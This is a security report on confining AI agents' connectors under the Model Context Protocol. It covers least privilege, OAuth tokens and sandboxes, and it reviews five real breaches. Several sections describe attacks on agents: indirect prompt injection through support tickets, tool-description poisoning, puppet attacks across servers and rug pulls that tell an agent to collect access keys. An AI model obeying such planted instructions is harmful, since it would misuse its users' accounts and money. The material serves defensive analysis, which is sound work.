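# Confining AI agents' connectors with least privilege, signed events and sandboxes

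## What is a connector, and how can it be compromised?

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent lets a model use outside systems to carry out tasks for someone, such as looking up an order, searching a mailbox, changing a database record or paying a bill. A connector is the software that links the agent to one of these systems. It holds the credentials for logging in to that system and carries messages in both directions. An attacker who controls a connector can therefore act on the outside system with the connector's authority and send text to the model.

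For some years developers wrote connectors by hand, and each of M model providers needed its own connector for each of N data sources. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an "M × N" problem. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call external tools, so one connector can serve any agent that follows the standard. Adoption was fast, and the project's announcement of its July 2026 version put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a study of some 177,000 MCP tools in which the share that change something in the outside world, rather than only read from it, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and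 February 2026.

### One call, step by step

MCP divides the work between three kinds of program, which Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls host, client and server. The host is the application that runs the agent. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the agent, and is the most common kind of connector. The client is protocol code inside the host that connects to exactly one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients.

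Suppose a small online shop has a support agent. The shop's help desk, a hosted service, stores customer complaints as tickets. When a customer writes in, the help desk sends the host a webhook, an HTTP request that notifies another system of an event, and the host wakes the agent. The agent reads the ticket through the ticket connector and, if the complaint is valid, issues a refund through the refund connector. Each connector has an access token, a string that lets anyone who presents it act on an account within set limits. The ticket connector's token is for the help desk, and the refund connector's is for the shop's payment provider.

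Now a customer writes that the kettle from order 1043 arrived cracked.

1. The host has already asked each server for its list of tools. Every entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments. The host gives these definitions to the model, along with the shop's instructions and the event from the help desk.
2. The model replies with a structured request: call the tool that reads tickets, with this ticket number. The request is only text, and the model has no way to reach the help desk by itself. But the choice of tool is the model's, which is what Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) means by describing tools as "model-controlled".
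3. The host parses the request and checks it against its policy. For a risky action it may stop and ask a person.
4. The client for that server sends the request on as a JSON-RPC message, JSON-RPC being a common format for calling a function in another program.
5. The server calls the help desk with its own token and receives the ticket.
6. The server returns the ticket's text to the client, and the host adds it to the model's context, the body of text that the model reads before it decides what to do next.

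The model reads about the kettle and asks for a refund, and the same steps run again with the refund connector. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as ending when the model gives a final answer or the host stops it, for instance after too many calls. A server may also respond to a call with a question, such as whether the shop means to refund the full price. The client then resends the original call with the answer attached.

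The payment provider has no information about the ticket or the kettle. It pays when it receives a request with a valid token, so any check that a refund is proper has to happen earlier, in the model, the host or the connector.

Under MCP's design, the host keeps the full conversation and gives each server only the information it needs, and no server should be able to see into another. The host's developers have to implement these principles because, as Bühler and colleagues point out, MCP defines messages and roles but leaves enforcement to whoever builds the application. The help desk's webhook is outside this design because it goes straight to an address on the host without passing through an MCP server.

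### Local and remote servers

Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers are small programs that run on the user's own computer. The client can launch such a server as a subprocess and exchange messages with it through standard input and output. The protocol's documentation gives the example of the file-reading server that Anthropic's Claude Desktop application starts. A remote server runs as an independent process elsewhere, serves many clients and receives their requests over HTTP. The documentation's example is the official server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, which runs on Sentry's own platform.

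The difference matters because a subprocess normally inherits the rights of the program that started it. Bühler and colleagues find that many local servers run this way, without isolation. Suppose the shop's ticket connector is local. Its job is to fetch tickets, but it can also open any file that the shop's account on that machine can open, including saved passwords and the keys for logging in to other computers.

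If the refund connector is remote, it has no access to the shop's disk and receives only what the client sends it. The shop can't see the connector's code, and the connector's operator can replace that code at any time without the shop installing anything. An intruder who breaks into the operator's systems may reach the tokens of many shops at once. Gaire and colleagues report a warning that people who don't distinguish local programs from remote services misjudge which privileges they are granting. That seems right, and a shop owner who clicks "add connector" may not know which of the two she has added.

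### Five ways to compromise an integration

Acharya and Gupta sort attacks on MCP systems into 23 vectors under seven headings. A coarser grouping by where the fault lies is enough to tell which defence could help.

The simplest way to compromise a connector is through malicious or altered code. An attacker can publish a malicious server under a useful name, take over a legitimate server's package, or tamper with a library it depends on. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also describes an attack through the start-up command. A host launches a local server by running a command from its configuration, so an attacker who can write to that configuration can supply a different command. Reading the code may not reveal an attack. Bühler and colleagues reproduce a "Google Maps" server whose lookup function builds a network address from numeric character codes and uses it in place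 of Google's, so the address never appears in the source as readable text. At the shop, an altered ticket connector would still fetch tickets but also send a copy of each to an outsider.

A connector can also be badly written, even if its developer meant no harm. Most such flaws are old ones, such as database commands inserted through a form field or file names that lead outside the intended folder. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, argue that many severe failures of coding agents are classical software problems that agents only speed up by chaining tools together. The client can be flawed too. MCP's security guide describes clients that open a sign-in address through the operating system's command shell, so a command hidden in the address runs on the user's machine. At the shop, the ticket connector saves attachments under whatever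 file name the customer chose, and one customer chooses a name that overwrites a file elsewhere on the disk.

An attacker who steals a connector's credentials doesn't need to compromise the connector. Tokens leak through files, logs and tool arguments, and anyone who has a token can use it. For example, an attacker who finds the refund connector's token in a log file can call the payment provider directly. These calls don't pass through the host, so its policy check never runs.

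MCP's July 2026 version removed sessions, so a server that has to remember something between calls now issues a handle, such as a shopping-cart number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Careless developers could mistake a handle for a credential. Under the security guide, servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. If the refund connector ignored that rule, anyone who guessed the number of a half-finished refund could finish it.

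An attacker can also forge the message that starts the agent. If he learns the address to which the help desk sends its webhooks, he can send a fake one there saying that order 1043 has come back to the warehouse and is due a refund. If the host does not check where the message came from, the agent starts processing a return that never happened. In a replay attack, the attacker captures a genuine message and sends it again, hoping for a second refund. Researchers have paid little attention to attacks that use these messages. Acharya and Gupta compared three benchmarks of MCP attacks, and none of them included replay.

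In the last case, the connector is trustworthy, its code is sound, its token is safe and the event is real, but the ticket contains a sentence telling the model that the shop has changed its policy and that it should refund this customer's last ten orders. The ticket connector delivers the sentence, as it should, and the model may obey it. This is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in data the agent reads as if it were an instruction. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, attributes it to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The brief distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types into the system, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants the text in a web page, document or tool output that the system later retrieves. The indirect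 form is the one that matters for connectors. A help desk exists to accept text from strangers, so the shop cannot prevent this attack by choosing its connectors more carefully.

### Tool poisoning and rug pulls

A hostile connector can exploit the same weakness in the model, and a tool's description is a better place to put the text, because the model reads every description when it chooses a tool, while the user often never sees it. Placing hostile instructions there is called tool poisoning. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a tool for fetching company data whose altered description steers the agent towards a confidential file. The tool's code may be harmless, since the agent itself reads the file with its own access rights.

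A poisoned tool can also cause damage through other tools. The definitions from all the servers go to one model, so a description on one server can change how the agent uses another, a variant that Bühler and colleagues call a puppet attack. Suppose the shop's ticket connector describes its tool as reading tickets, and adds that refunds must now go to a new clearing account. The refund connector has not been tampered with, but if its tool accepts a destination for the money, it pays the thief. This doesn't break MCP's principle that one server cannot see into another, because the ticket connector affects refunds only through the model.

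Models vary in how susceptible they are to this attack, and published success rates go out of date quickly. Acharya and Gupta quote a rate of 72.8% against o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a benchmark of 1,312 malicious cases built on 45 real servers. That rate should not be assumed for current models, but their explanation for it is more durable: the attack exploits a model's skill at following instructions, so a more capable model is not automatically safer.

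In a rug pull, a connector is harmless when the user approves it but becomes malicious afterwards. In an example from Bühler and colleagues, a weather tool works normally until its third call, when its description changes to include instructions for the agent to read the system's configuration and collect any access keys in it. Acharya and Gupta add two less noticeable forms. A server can roll back to an old version with a known weakness, or it can expand its powers gradually so that no single step looks alarming.

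Hosts periodically fetch the list of tools again, which lets a rug pull deliver a new description to the model through the same channel as the old one. A host that keeps a copy of the approved description can detect this change, but it cannot detect a change to a remote server's code when the description stays the same.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the first of two ideas from older computer security that explain why these attacks do so much harm. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in 1975, in a passage that Hegelich and colleagues quote, that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They also held that a program should have no access to anything until somebody grants it. Hegelich and colleagues argue that coding agents routinely reverse this default, because once installed they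 inherit the user's files, credentials and network access, and then read text from strangers.

For the shop, least privilege means that the ticket connector can read tickets but not delete them, and the refund connector cannot change the bank account that receives the shop's takings. Neither needs access to the saved passwords. These restrictions limit what an attacker gains when one of the attacks described above succeeds, but they don't prevent the attacks.

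A support agent with exactly the right permissions can still issue the wrong refund, because issuing refunds is its job. Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in 1988 and called it the confused deputy, a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on his behalf. In the words that Hegelich and colleagues quote, such a program "serves two masters and carries some authority from each", and it "has no way to keep them apart". The support agent fits this description closely, since its masters are the shop and whoever wrote the last ticket.

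Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it. The caller gives the deputy a capability for the one object concerned, and the deputy uses it instead of its own general authority. In the shop example, the agent would start with the right to refund order 1043 and no other. If a sentence in the ticket mentioned ten earlier orders, the agent would have no right to refund them, however the model interpreted that sentence.

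A connector can be a confused deputy even when no model is involved. MCP's security guide uses the term for an attack on proxies, which are servers that connect many agents to one outside service. Suppose the refund connector is a proxy that uses one fixed ID with the payment provider. The shop's owner signs in once, and the provider stores a cookie in her browser recording that she consented to that ID. An attacker then registers his own client with the proxy, gives his own address as the destination for sign-in codes, and sends the owner a link. When she clicks it, the provider finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for an access token to the connector. The attack works only if the proxy accepts new clients automatically and doesn't ask the owner to approve each one.

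### Three yardsticks

To judge a defence, we need to know what it is supposed to preserve, and Acharya and Gupta offer definitions. They model an MCP system as a series of states. Each state records which connections are open, what each agent knows and what permissions it has, and every MCP operation moves the system to the next state. A security property is a condition that must hold at each step of every possible series. Three of their properties can be stated well in plain words.

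Tool integrity means that the tool that runs is the one somebody approved. Formally, a tool's definition at every call must be identical to the approved definition. A host can check this by storing a cryptographic hash of the approved definition (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) and comparing it with the current definition's hash before each call. The formal requirement is weaker than the plain one because it covers the definition but not the code behind it. Acharya and Gupta list this gap among the open problems.

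Privilege boundedness requires that the agent's effective permissions never exceed the overlap between its own grants and the permissions that the tools in use declare. If the shop grants its agent only refunds, and the refund connector declares both refunds and payouts, the agent can only issue refunds.

Data confinement means that data reaches only those cleared for it. Each piece of data has a label, and so does each group of servers that share a trust policy. Data may move between groups only if the labels allow it or somebody has explicitly authorised the release. For example, a customer's name may go to the payment provider but not to the stranger who altered the ticket connector.

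Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that the framework is theoretical, and nobody had built or tested it when they published it in April 2026. It also has a fourth property, context isolation, which prevents what an agent learns from one server from influencing its calls to another unless a policy permits it. The support agent would need such a policy, because its purpose is to use tickets to decide refunds.

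The three conditions do not catch every compromise on the list. A forged return notice can leave every definition, permission and label in order, because none of the conditions concerns who sent the message that triggered the agent. The conditions also miss a customer's ticket that persuades the agent to refund a kettle that was never cracked, since the tool is approved, the refund is within the agent's authority, and no data has gone where it shouldn't.

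## What happened when real connectors were compromised?

Five breaches disclosed between August 2025 and November 2026 give some idea of how attackers compromise connectors. None of the published accounts describes a model following planted instructions. In four of the five, the attackers obtained tokens and the access those tokens granted. Investigators seldom discuss which defence would have helped, so we mostly have to infer that from the facts they published.

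### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their clients and support cases. These connections used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one application access to an account on another without sharing the password. Drift held the resulting access tokens.

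Attackers stole the tokens and used them from as early as 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, an advisory from Google's threat researchers (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They ran queries to count the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a system, and exported records in bulk. Then they searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. One of their programs used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests that it was written to work through many organisations.

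Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though some may have lost nothing. According to the security firm Field Effect, Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and worked with Salesforce to revoke all of Drift's tokens the next day. The attackers had deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived, so victims could still check what data had been taken. On 28 August Google's researchers warned that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially stolen.

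Once the attackers had the tokens, they called Salesforce directly, without using Drift's code. Neither a signature on Drift's software nor a sandbox, which restricts the files, programs and network addresses a process can reach, would have stopped them. Larsen and colleagues don't explain in their advisory how the tokens left Salesloft, so we can't judge from it whether a sandbox could have kept them in.

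Narrower permissions would probably have reduced the damage. In the Google part of the breach, for example, the tokens opened only the mailboxes set up to work with Drift, not other accounts at the same company. Restricting where calls could come from would probably have helped too. Of the 20 network addresses listed in the advisory, 18 are exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' location. If Drift's tokens had worked only from Salesloft's own servers, calls from those addresses would have failed.

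Larsen and colleagues advise Salesforce customers to set session time-outs, which limit how long a hijacked session lasts. Time-outs alone are a weaker protection because the thieves also had refresh tokens, which an application exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

### postmark-mcp, September 2025

Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, maintains an official MCP server on GitHub. A developer unconnected to the company copied the server's code and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, citing Koi Security's findings, reports that in version 1.0.16 he added a line that BCC'd his own address on every email. The connector kept sending mail as its users expected.

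Koi called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use. It had about 1,500 downloads a week, and Koi's co-founder Idan Dardikman estimated that it exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. That estimate is rough because a download count doesn't show how many people use a package or how much mail they send. The emails included password resets, and whoever opens a reset link first may be able to take over the account.

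It is unclear how long the forwarding lasted. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* reports that it went on "for months", while BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP Server discovered, stealing data from AI-Powered email systems* dates it from September 2025. CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2025), a bulletin from Austria's computer emergency team, listed Koi's report on 29 September, so if the forwarding began that month, the backdoor ran for less than a month before it became public. Koi's software had flagged a change in the package's behaviour. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm, but that did not protect people who had already installed it.

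This was a rug pull, and the developer did not break into anything. "We literally handed him the keys," Dardikman said. A signature on the release would have proved only that version 1.0.16 came from the same person as the versions before it. The signature would have helped if users had also checked that the signer was Postmark. A simpler precaution, staying on an earlier version until somebody had read the changes, would also have kept the extra line out. Koi recommends checking both a server's origin and each of its updates.

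The egress allowlist included in many sandboxes, which lists the only network addresses a process may contact, would probably not have stopped this attack. The connector had to reach Postmark to do its job, and the stolen copy went to an extra recipient on a message that Postmark was already delivering. A person approving each email in the host would also have missed the extra address if the connector's code added it after the call had left the host. A rule at the mail service restricting who may receive the company's messages could have stopped the copies, but few businesses could operate with a short list of permitted recipients.

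### Vercel, April 2026

The breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, began at Context.ai, a firm with which Vercel had no contract. In June 2025 Context.ai launched an office suite in which AI agents built documents and could act in a user's other applications. Context.ai reports in its statement, *Security Update* (2026), that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions.

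Trend Micro, a security company, traces the intrusion to a Lumma Stealer infection at Context.ai in about February 2026. Lumma Stealer is malware that collects saved credentials. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired investigators, warned one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down. It did not discover the theft of its users' OAuth tokens until April, through information from Vercel and further investigation of its own.

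By then the attackers had taken over the employee's Google account. According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), they used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there into Vercel's internal systems. There they decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts and that often include passwords and keys.

Vercel let customers mark a variable as sensitive, after which nobody could read its value back. The attackers got variables without that mark, but Arcade, which sells connector software, reports no evidence that they read any marked ones. The protection seems to have worked, but customers had to turn it on, and a database password left unmarked was as readable as any other unmarked variable.

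Vercel describes the victims as a limited subset of its customers, plus a small number of accounts found later, and gives no total. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone using the name of the ShinyHunters extortion group offered the data for $2 million. Vercel and several partners checked the software packages Vercel publishes for other developers and found no tampering. Tampering would have been more alarming, because altered packages would have spread the attack to people who had never used Vercel's hosting.

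Least privilege could have stopped this attack early. Context.ai points out that Vercel's Google settings seem to have allowed an employee to grant such broad access. Context.ai has an interest in saying so, but if an administrator had needed to approve the suite, the token might never have existed. A token limited to the documents the employee wanted help with would probably not have given anyone access to her whole Google account. Signed tool definitions would not have helped, because the attackers altered no tool. A sandbox around the suite's agents wouldn't have helped either if, as seems likely, the tokens were stored in the cloud environment outside it.

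The gap between March and April also matters because closing a connector doesn't cancel its tokens, which stay valid until they expire or somebody revokes them. Context.ai's hundreds of users couldn't revoke tokens they didn't know the intruder had.

### Composio, May 2026

When a user connects a GitHub, Gmail or Slack account, Composio stores the token and uses it to make calls on behalf of AI agents. This saves developers a lot of work but puts thousands of credentials in one place.

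Composio disclosed a breach on 21 May 2026, according to Metorial's *Composio Security Incident*. The security vendor Material Security reports that Composio disclosed the loss of 5,001 tokens for GitHub, 12 for Gmail and a handful for other services. Composio also judged that the attackers might have taken 5,241 API keys, which developers use to call a service from their own programs, and it revoked all of those keys.

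Accounts differ on how the attacker got into Composio. Two sites summarise an analysis by the security company P0 Security. According to NHI Mgmt Group's summary, the attacker moved through internal monitoring to the systems that repair faults automatically, registered malicious tools and ran code. Plushcap's *The Composio breach* adds that the code ran inside the sandbox where Composio executes tools. A column in Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* instead treats the Vercel and Composio breaches as the same attack run twice, with a stolen OAuth token as the entry point both times.

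P0's version is more specific and fits better with Composio's response. Composio (2026) reports that it temporarily took down auxiliary environments and background services and disguised its internal routes, which are sensible steps against someone who came through internal systems. A stolen token may still have played a part earlier in the attack.

If P0 is right, this is the only one of the five cases in which hostile code ran inside a sandbox, and the credentials still got out. The summaries don't make clear whether the attacker broke out of the sandbox or found the credentials within its reach. If the credentials were within reach, a stronger sandbox would have helped little, and the fix would have been to keep the tokens where tool code could not read them. Composio might have blocked the malicious tools by running only those signed by an approved developer, unless the automation that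 the attacker controlled could also sign tools.

NHI Mgmt Group blames the standing authority that Composio's internal systems had over one another, and urges companies to treat such automation as a separate attack surface. On this view, least privilege applies to the systems behind a connector as much as to the connector itself.

Most of Composio's own fixes limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. It restricted each customer's API keys to network addresses that the customer had recently used. It stopped showing access tokens in one of its interfaces, even to customers who had turned masking off. It later listed key hashing among its changes, which prevents a thief who copies the stored hashes from logging in with them.

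Customers can also limit the loss by keeping some connections separate from a shared provider. Mintlify used Composio for some of the connections in its Slack agent and workflow product. It replaced the affected credentials and found no sign of compromise. GitHub tokens made up nearly all the OAuth tokens that Composio lost, but Mintlify's GitHub and GitLab connections had never gone through Composio, so the breach could not reach them.

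### Mittwald, October and November 2026

Mittwald, a German web host, ran an MCP server so that customers could connect AI assistants to mStudio, the control panel for their websites. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises in English a timeline of the attack that Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published on 7 November. An attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October. For several days he behaved like an ordinary customer, opened test accounts and tried simple attacks. On 27 October he registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later.

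The flaw let him read the session tokens of customers who had used the server. A website issues a session token after login so that the user does not have to log in again with every click. A thief with the token can skip the password check and any second check because the user has already passed them. Each token carried all of its customer's rights in mStudio, including access to all of the customer's projects. For an agency, that may include the websites of all its clients.

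An attacker was on Mittwald's systems for eight days before anyone noticed, according to *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026). Mittwald counted 56 compromised projects. On 4 November the company spotted unusual behaviour in one system, traced it to the MCP server and switched the server off. It revoked all session tokens and shut customers out of mStudio for about two days.

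Mittwald has found no customer data published online. *Mittwald* (2026), from KIberblick, a German site on AI and security, reports that the company tells customers individually whether the attacker copied their files, databases or mailboxes. Outsiders therefore can't add up the damage. The company also asked customers to look for login accounts they had not created. Eight days is long enough for an intruder to create another way in that still works after the first token is revoked.

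Meyer believes the attacker used AI tools, because some steps in the logs are only seconds apart. Ordinary scripts are fast too, and Mittwald has offered no other evidence. Attackers returned in the night before 12 November through a flaw in the company's website that was unrelated to the connector. Mittwald found no sign that they reached its internal systems. The MCP server was still offline a day later.

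By then, Mittwald had not explained the flaw or publicly established whether it lay in its own code or in an open-source MCP library, so it is unclear what would have prevented the breach. If the faulty code was genuine, it would have passed a signature check despite the flaw. A sandbox would have helped only if it separated the server from the store of tokens.

The case for narrower tokens, which both commentators make, is much stronger. David recommends scoped tokens and a security review before launch. KIberblick advises customers of other hosts to check whether they can limit a connector's token to single projects or to reading. With a token limited to one project, an assistant that maintains one website would have exposed only that site.

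### How the attacks began

| Case | Way in | What the attackers obtained | Time before discovery or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Stolen OAuth tokens | Salesforce records, some mailboxes | At least 10 days |
| postmark-mcp | Hostile line in an update | Copies of emails sent | Under a month, or "months" |
| Vercel | Stolen OAuth token | An employee's accounts, then customers' unmarked variables | About a month |
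| Composio | Internal automation, on the fuller account | OAuth tokens and API keys | Unknown |
| Mittwald | Flaw in the MCP server | Session tokens with customers' full rights | 8 days |

Two of the five, Drift and Vercel, began with an attacker holding a valid credential. Only postmark-mcp began with malicious code that users installed themselves. Malicious code also ran at Composio, but the attacker already had access by then.

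These counts depend on where one considers each attack to have started. Somebody had to get Drift's tokens out of Salesloft, and if Trend Micro is right, the attack that reached Vercel started with malware. The cases are more alike in their final step. Salesforce, Google and mStudio each received requests with a genuine token and answered them, much as the shop's payment provider would pay anyone who had the refund connector's token. That is a good reason to care about how much a token permits and how long it lasts.

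No published account describes an attacker getting in with a forged event. The Composio case comes closest, because systems that repair faults automatically must act on some report of a fault. If the attacker sent those systems false reports, requiring signatures on the reports might have stopped the attack, provided that the attacker couldn't produce the signatures too. However, the summaries of P0's analysis don't establish that the attacker sent false reports. The five cases therefore provide no evidence either way on whether signed events stop real attacks.

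Based on these inferences, least privilege looks most effective. It would probably have reduced the damage in every case except postmark-mcp, where the connector needed the same permission that its author abused. A check on the publisher's signature would have caught that one. It is hard to name a case where a sandbox would clearly have made the difference.

These five cases don't show that sandboxes fail, and they can't give a success rate for any defence, because nobody knows how many similar attacks were stopped. Companies publish a breach when they have customers to warn or when somebody else has exposed it. If a sandbox stops a hostile connector from reading a saved password, there is usually nobody to notify, so most of a good sandbox's successes go unrecorded. We know that some protections held, such as Vercel's sensitive variables, only because a larger breach around them became public.

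Some successful attacks are probably missing too. In an article contributed to The Hacker News, Material Security reported that 45% of organisations in its survey did nothing to monitor OAuth grants at scale, and another 33% relied on manual work such as spreadsheets. The company sells monitoring, so it has an interest in these figures, but an organisation that doesn't monitor its tokens is unlikely to notice when a stranger uses one. Prompt injection may be even harder to detect, because the real agent makes the calls with the real token, and an improper refund may look like any other refund in the logs.

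The list of breaches also doesn't measure how many connectors are weak. Researchers at Akamai describe back-end flaws in MCP servers, each caused by a different failure to check input. Such a flaw becomes a case like Mittwald's only if an attacker finds it before it is fixed and someone then notices the attacker.

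## How can the credentials a connector holds be limited?

When the refund connector runs on another company's computers, each refund depends on two credentials. The client uses a client token to call the connector, and the connector uses a provider credential to call the payment provider. A thief with the client token can use the connector's tools, but one with the provider credential can bypass the connector and access the shop's payment account directly, much as the Drift attackers accessed Salesforce. MCP's authorization rules govern how a client gets its token but leave the provider credential mostly to the connector's developer, who must keep it separate from the client token.

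### From the first request to a token

MCP uses OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the standard behind Drift's connections. A program called an authorization server signs the user in, asks for her consent and issues tokens. The connector's operator or a separate login company may run this server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the final July 2026 specification, describes the sequence. Suppose the shop's owner has just added the refund connector.

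1. The client sends the connector a request without a token. The connector refuses it and returns the address of a short document about itself. It should also list the scopes the client needs, a scope being a named limit on what a token permits, such as creating refunds.
2. The client downloads the document, which names at least one authorization server. It then downloads that server's own description, with the addresses for signing in and for collecting tokens.
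3. The client needs an ID at the authorization server. The developer may have registered one in advance. Otherwise the client can use a web address as its ID, and the authorization server reads the client's name and return address there.
4. The client generates a random secret and opens the owner's browser at the sign-in page. It passes along a hash of the secret, the scopes it wants and the connector's address.
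5. The owner signs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with an authorization code, which the client can exchange once for a token.
6. The client sends the code and the original secret to the token address. The authorization server hashes the secret, compares the result with the hash from step 4 and issues an access token only if they match.
7. The client attaches the token to every request it makes to the connector.

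This use of a secret and its hash is called PKCE. Someone who intercepts the code on its way through the browser can't exchange it without the secret. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

The token has scopes, an expiry time and an audience, which is the service it is meant for. The connector must reject a request if the token has expired. If the token is valid but lacks a scope, the connector should reply with the scopes the operation needs, and the client can ask the owner for a new token. The client requests its old scopes along with the new ones so that it keeps its existing access. A client that does this often will end up with a broad token unless somebody resets it.

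Only step 5 involves a person's judgement, so a lot depends on what the consent page shows. *Securing MCP servers*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, requires the page to show the client's name, the scopes and the host that will receive the tokens. Its sample page gives each scope its own tick box, so the owner could let an agent read payments without letting it refund them. But the boxes start ticked, so an owner in a hurry is likely to approve everything.

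### Why a token should work at only one service

Suppose the shop also has a newsletter connector that uses the same authorization server as the refund connector. The client has to send its newsletter token to the newsletter connector. If that connector is hostile, its operator can present the same token to the refund connector. The token is genuine and hasn't expired, so the refund connector may issue refunds unless it checks the token's audience.

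An MCP server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. The client names the intended server in the "resource" field, both when it requests sign-in and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. Some authorization servers don't support this field. Clients must send it anyway, but according to Model Context Protocol, it ties a token to the intended server only where the authorization server supports it.

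FastMCP, a Python toolkit for building MCP servers, had a flaw in how its OAuth component handled the resource field. According to *CVE-2025-69196*, a vulnerability notice from the security company Kodem, the component issued tokens for a general base address instead of the server the client had named. Tokens for different servers behind that address could therefore have had the same audience, and a server checking the audience could not have told whether a token was meant for it or for another. Version 2.14.2 fixed the flaw.

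The specification also forbids a connector from passing the client's token to a third system, even though this would save the developer from obtaining and storing a second credential. If the connector passed the token on, the payment provider would have to accept a token meant for the connector, and anyone who stole it from the client could use it with the provider directly. The thief would then bypass any limit set in the connector, such as a €100 cap on refunds. The provider would also find it hard to tell from its records whether a call came from the connector or from someone else with the same token.

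The connector should instead act as an OAuth client of the payment provider and get its own token. Cloudflare's *Authorization* describes this setup for servers that sign users in through GitHub or Google. The MCP server communicates with the outside service and issues a separate token to the client. GitHub would not accept that token, so someone who stole it from the client could use it only at the MCP server.

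This separation protects the provider credential from theft at the client, but it leaves the more valuable of the two credentials stored in the connector.

### A stolen key and a stolen token

Payment providers often give a business an account key, a fixed string that works until somebody cancels it. A more limited credential would be a token that lasts ten minutes and permits only refunds.

| | Long-lived account key | Ten-minute, refund-only token |
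|---|---|---|
| What a thief can do | Whatever the account allows, perhaps including payouts and changes to the shop's bank details | Issue refunds |
| How long it works | Until the shop or the provider cancels it | Ten minutes at most |
| What the shop must check afterwards | Every change since the theft, whose date it may not know | Refunds issued within ten minutes |

The token can still do damage. If a thief copies it with five minutes left and the provider accepts one refund a second, he can issue 300 refunds, which at €40 each would cost the shop €12,000. He may not gain much if the provider returns money only to the card that made the purchase. With the account key, he could change the shop's bank details and collect its takings until someone noticed. The intruder at Mittwald had eight days, far longer than the ten minutes this token lasts.

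The discussion so far has assumed a thief who has only a copy of the credential. An attacker who controls the running connector is harder to defend against, because he can use the credential without copying it. The four measures below differ in how much protection they give against this second attacker.

#### Narrower scopes

If a connector's credential is scoped only to refunds, someone who steals it or takes over the connector can't reach the shop's bank details but can still issue refunds. A scope normally covers a kind of operation, so it can't limit refunds to "order 1043, up to €40". Enforcing that limit requires checking the arguments of each call.

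The shop is also limited to the scopes its provider offers. If the provider has a single scope for all payment actions, the shop can't get a token that only allows refunds.

The connector largely determines which scopes a client requests. The client should request the scopes listed in the connector's first reply. If the reply lists none, the client falls back on every scope in the connector's document. Under the Model Context Protocol, the document's list is meant to be the minimum for basic use, but the connector's developer writes it. If a careless developer lists every scope, clients will get tokens for all of them, provided their users consent.

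#### Short lifetimes

Giving a token a short lifetime helps most when the token leaks into a log or backup that nobody reads until later. It helps much less if the thief also gets the refresh token, as the Drift attackers did.

For clients that can't keep a secret, such as desktop applications, the specification requires authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens. Each use produces a new refresh token and invalidates the old one. If a thief uses a stolen token first, the real client's next attempt will use a token that is no longer valid. The server can treat this reuse as a sign of theft and cancel the whole grant. Rotation therefore detects theft more than it prevents it, and detection depends on the real client still being active.

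An attacker who controls the running connector gets each new token as it arrives, so the ten-minute limit doesn't hinder him while he remains there. The limit helps once he loses access, because any access token he took soon stops working. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, recommends that a connector fetch its credential when it makes a call instead of loading it at start-up. A credential loaded at start-up can sit in memory for weeks.

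#### Tokens bound to a key

The tokens described so far are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. An OAuth extension called DPoP ties a token to a cryptographic key. The refund connector creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one when it asks for a token. The authorization server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the connector signs a short statement of the request's type, address and time. The payment provider checks that the signature is valid and that the key matches the fingerprint.

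A thief who finds this token in a log can't use it, because he can't sign a new statement without the private key. Copying an old statement is of little use to him because it fits only one type of request to one address and soon expires. This protection fails if the connector keeps the private key in the same file as the token, since a thief who steals the file gets both. Operators can avoid this with a hardware module or key store that signs on request but never reveals the key.

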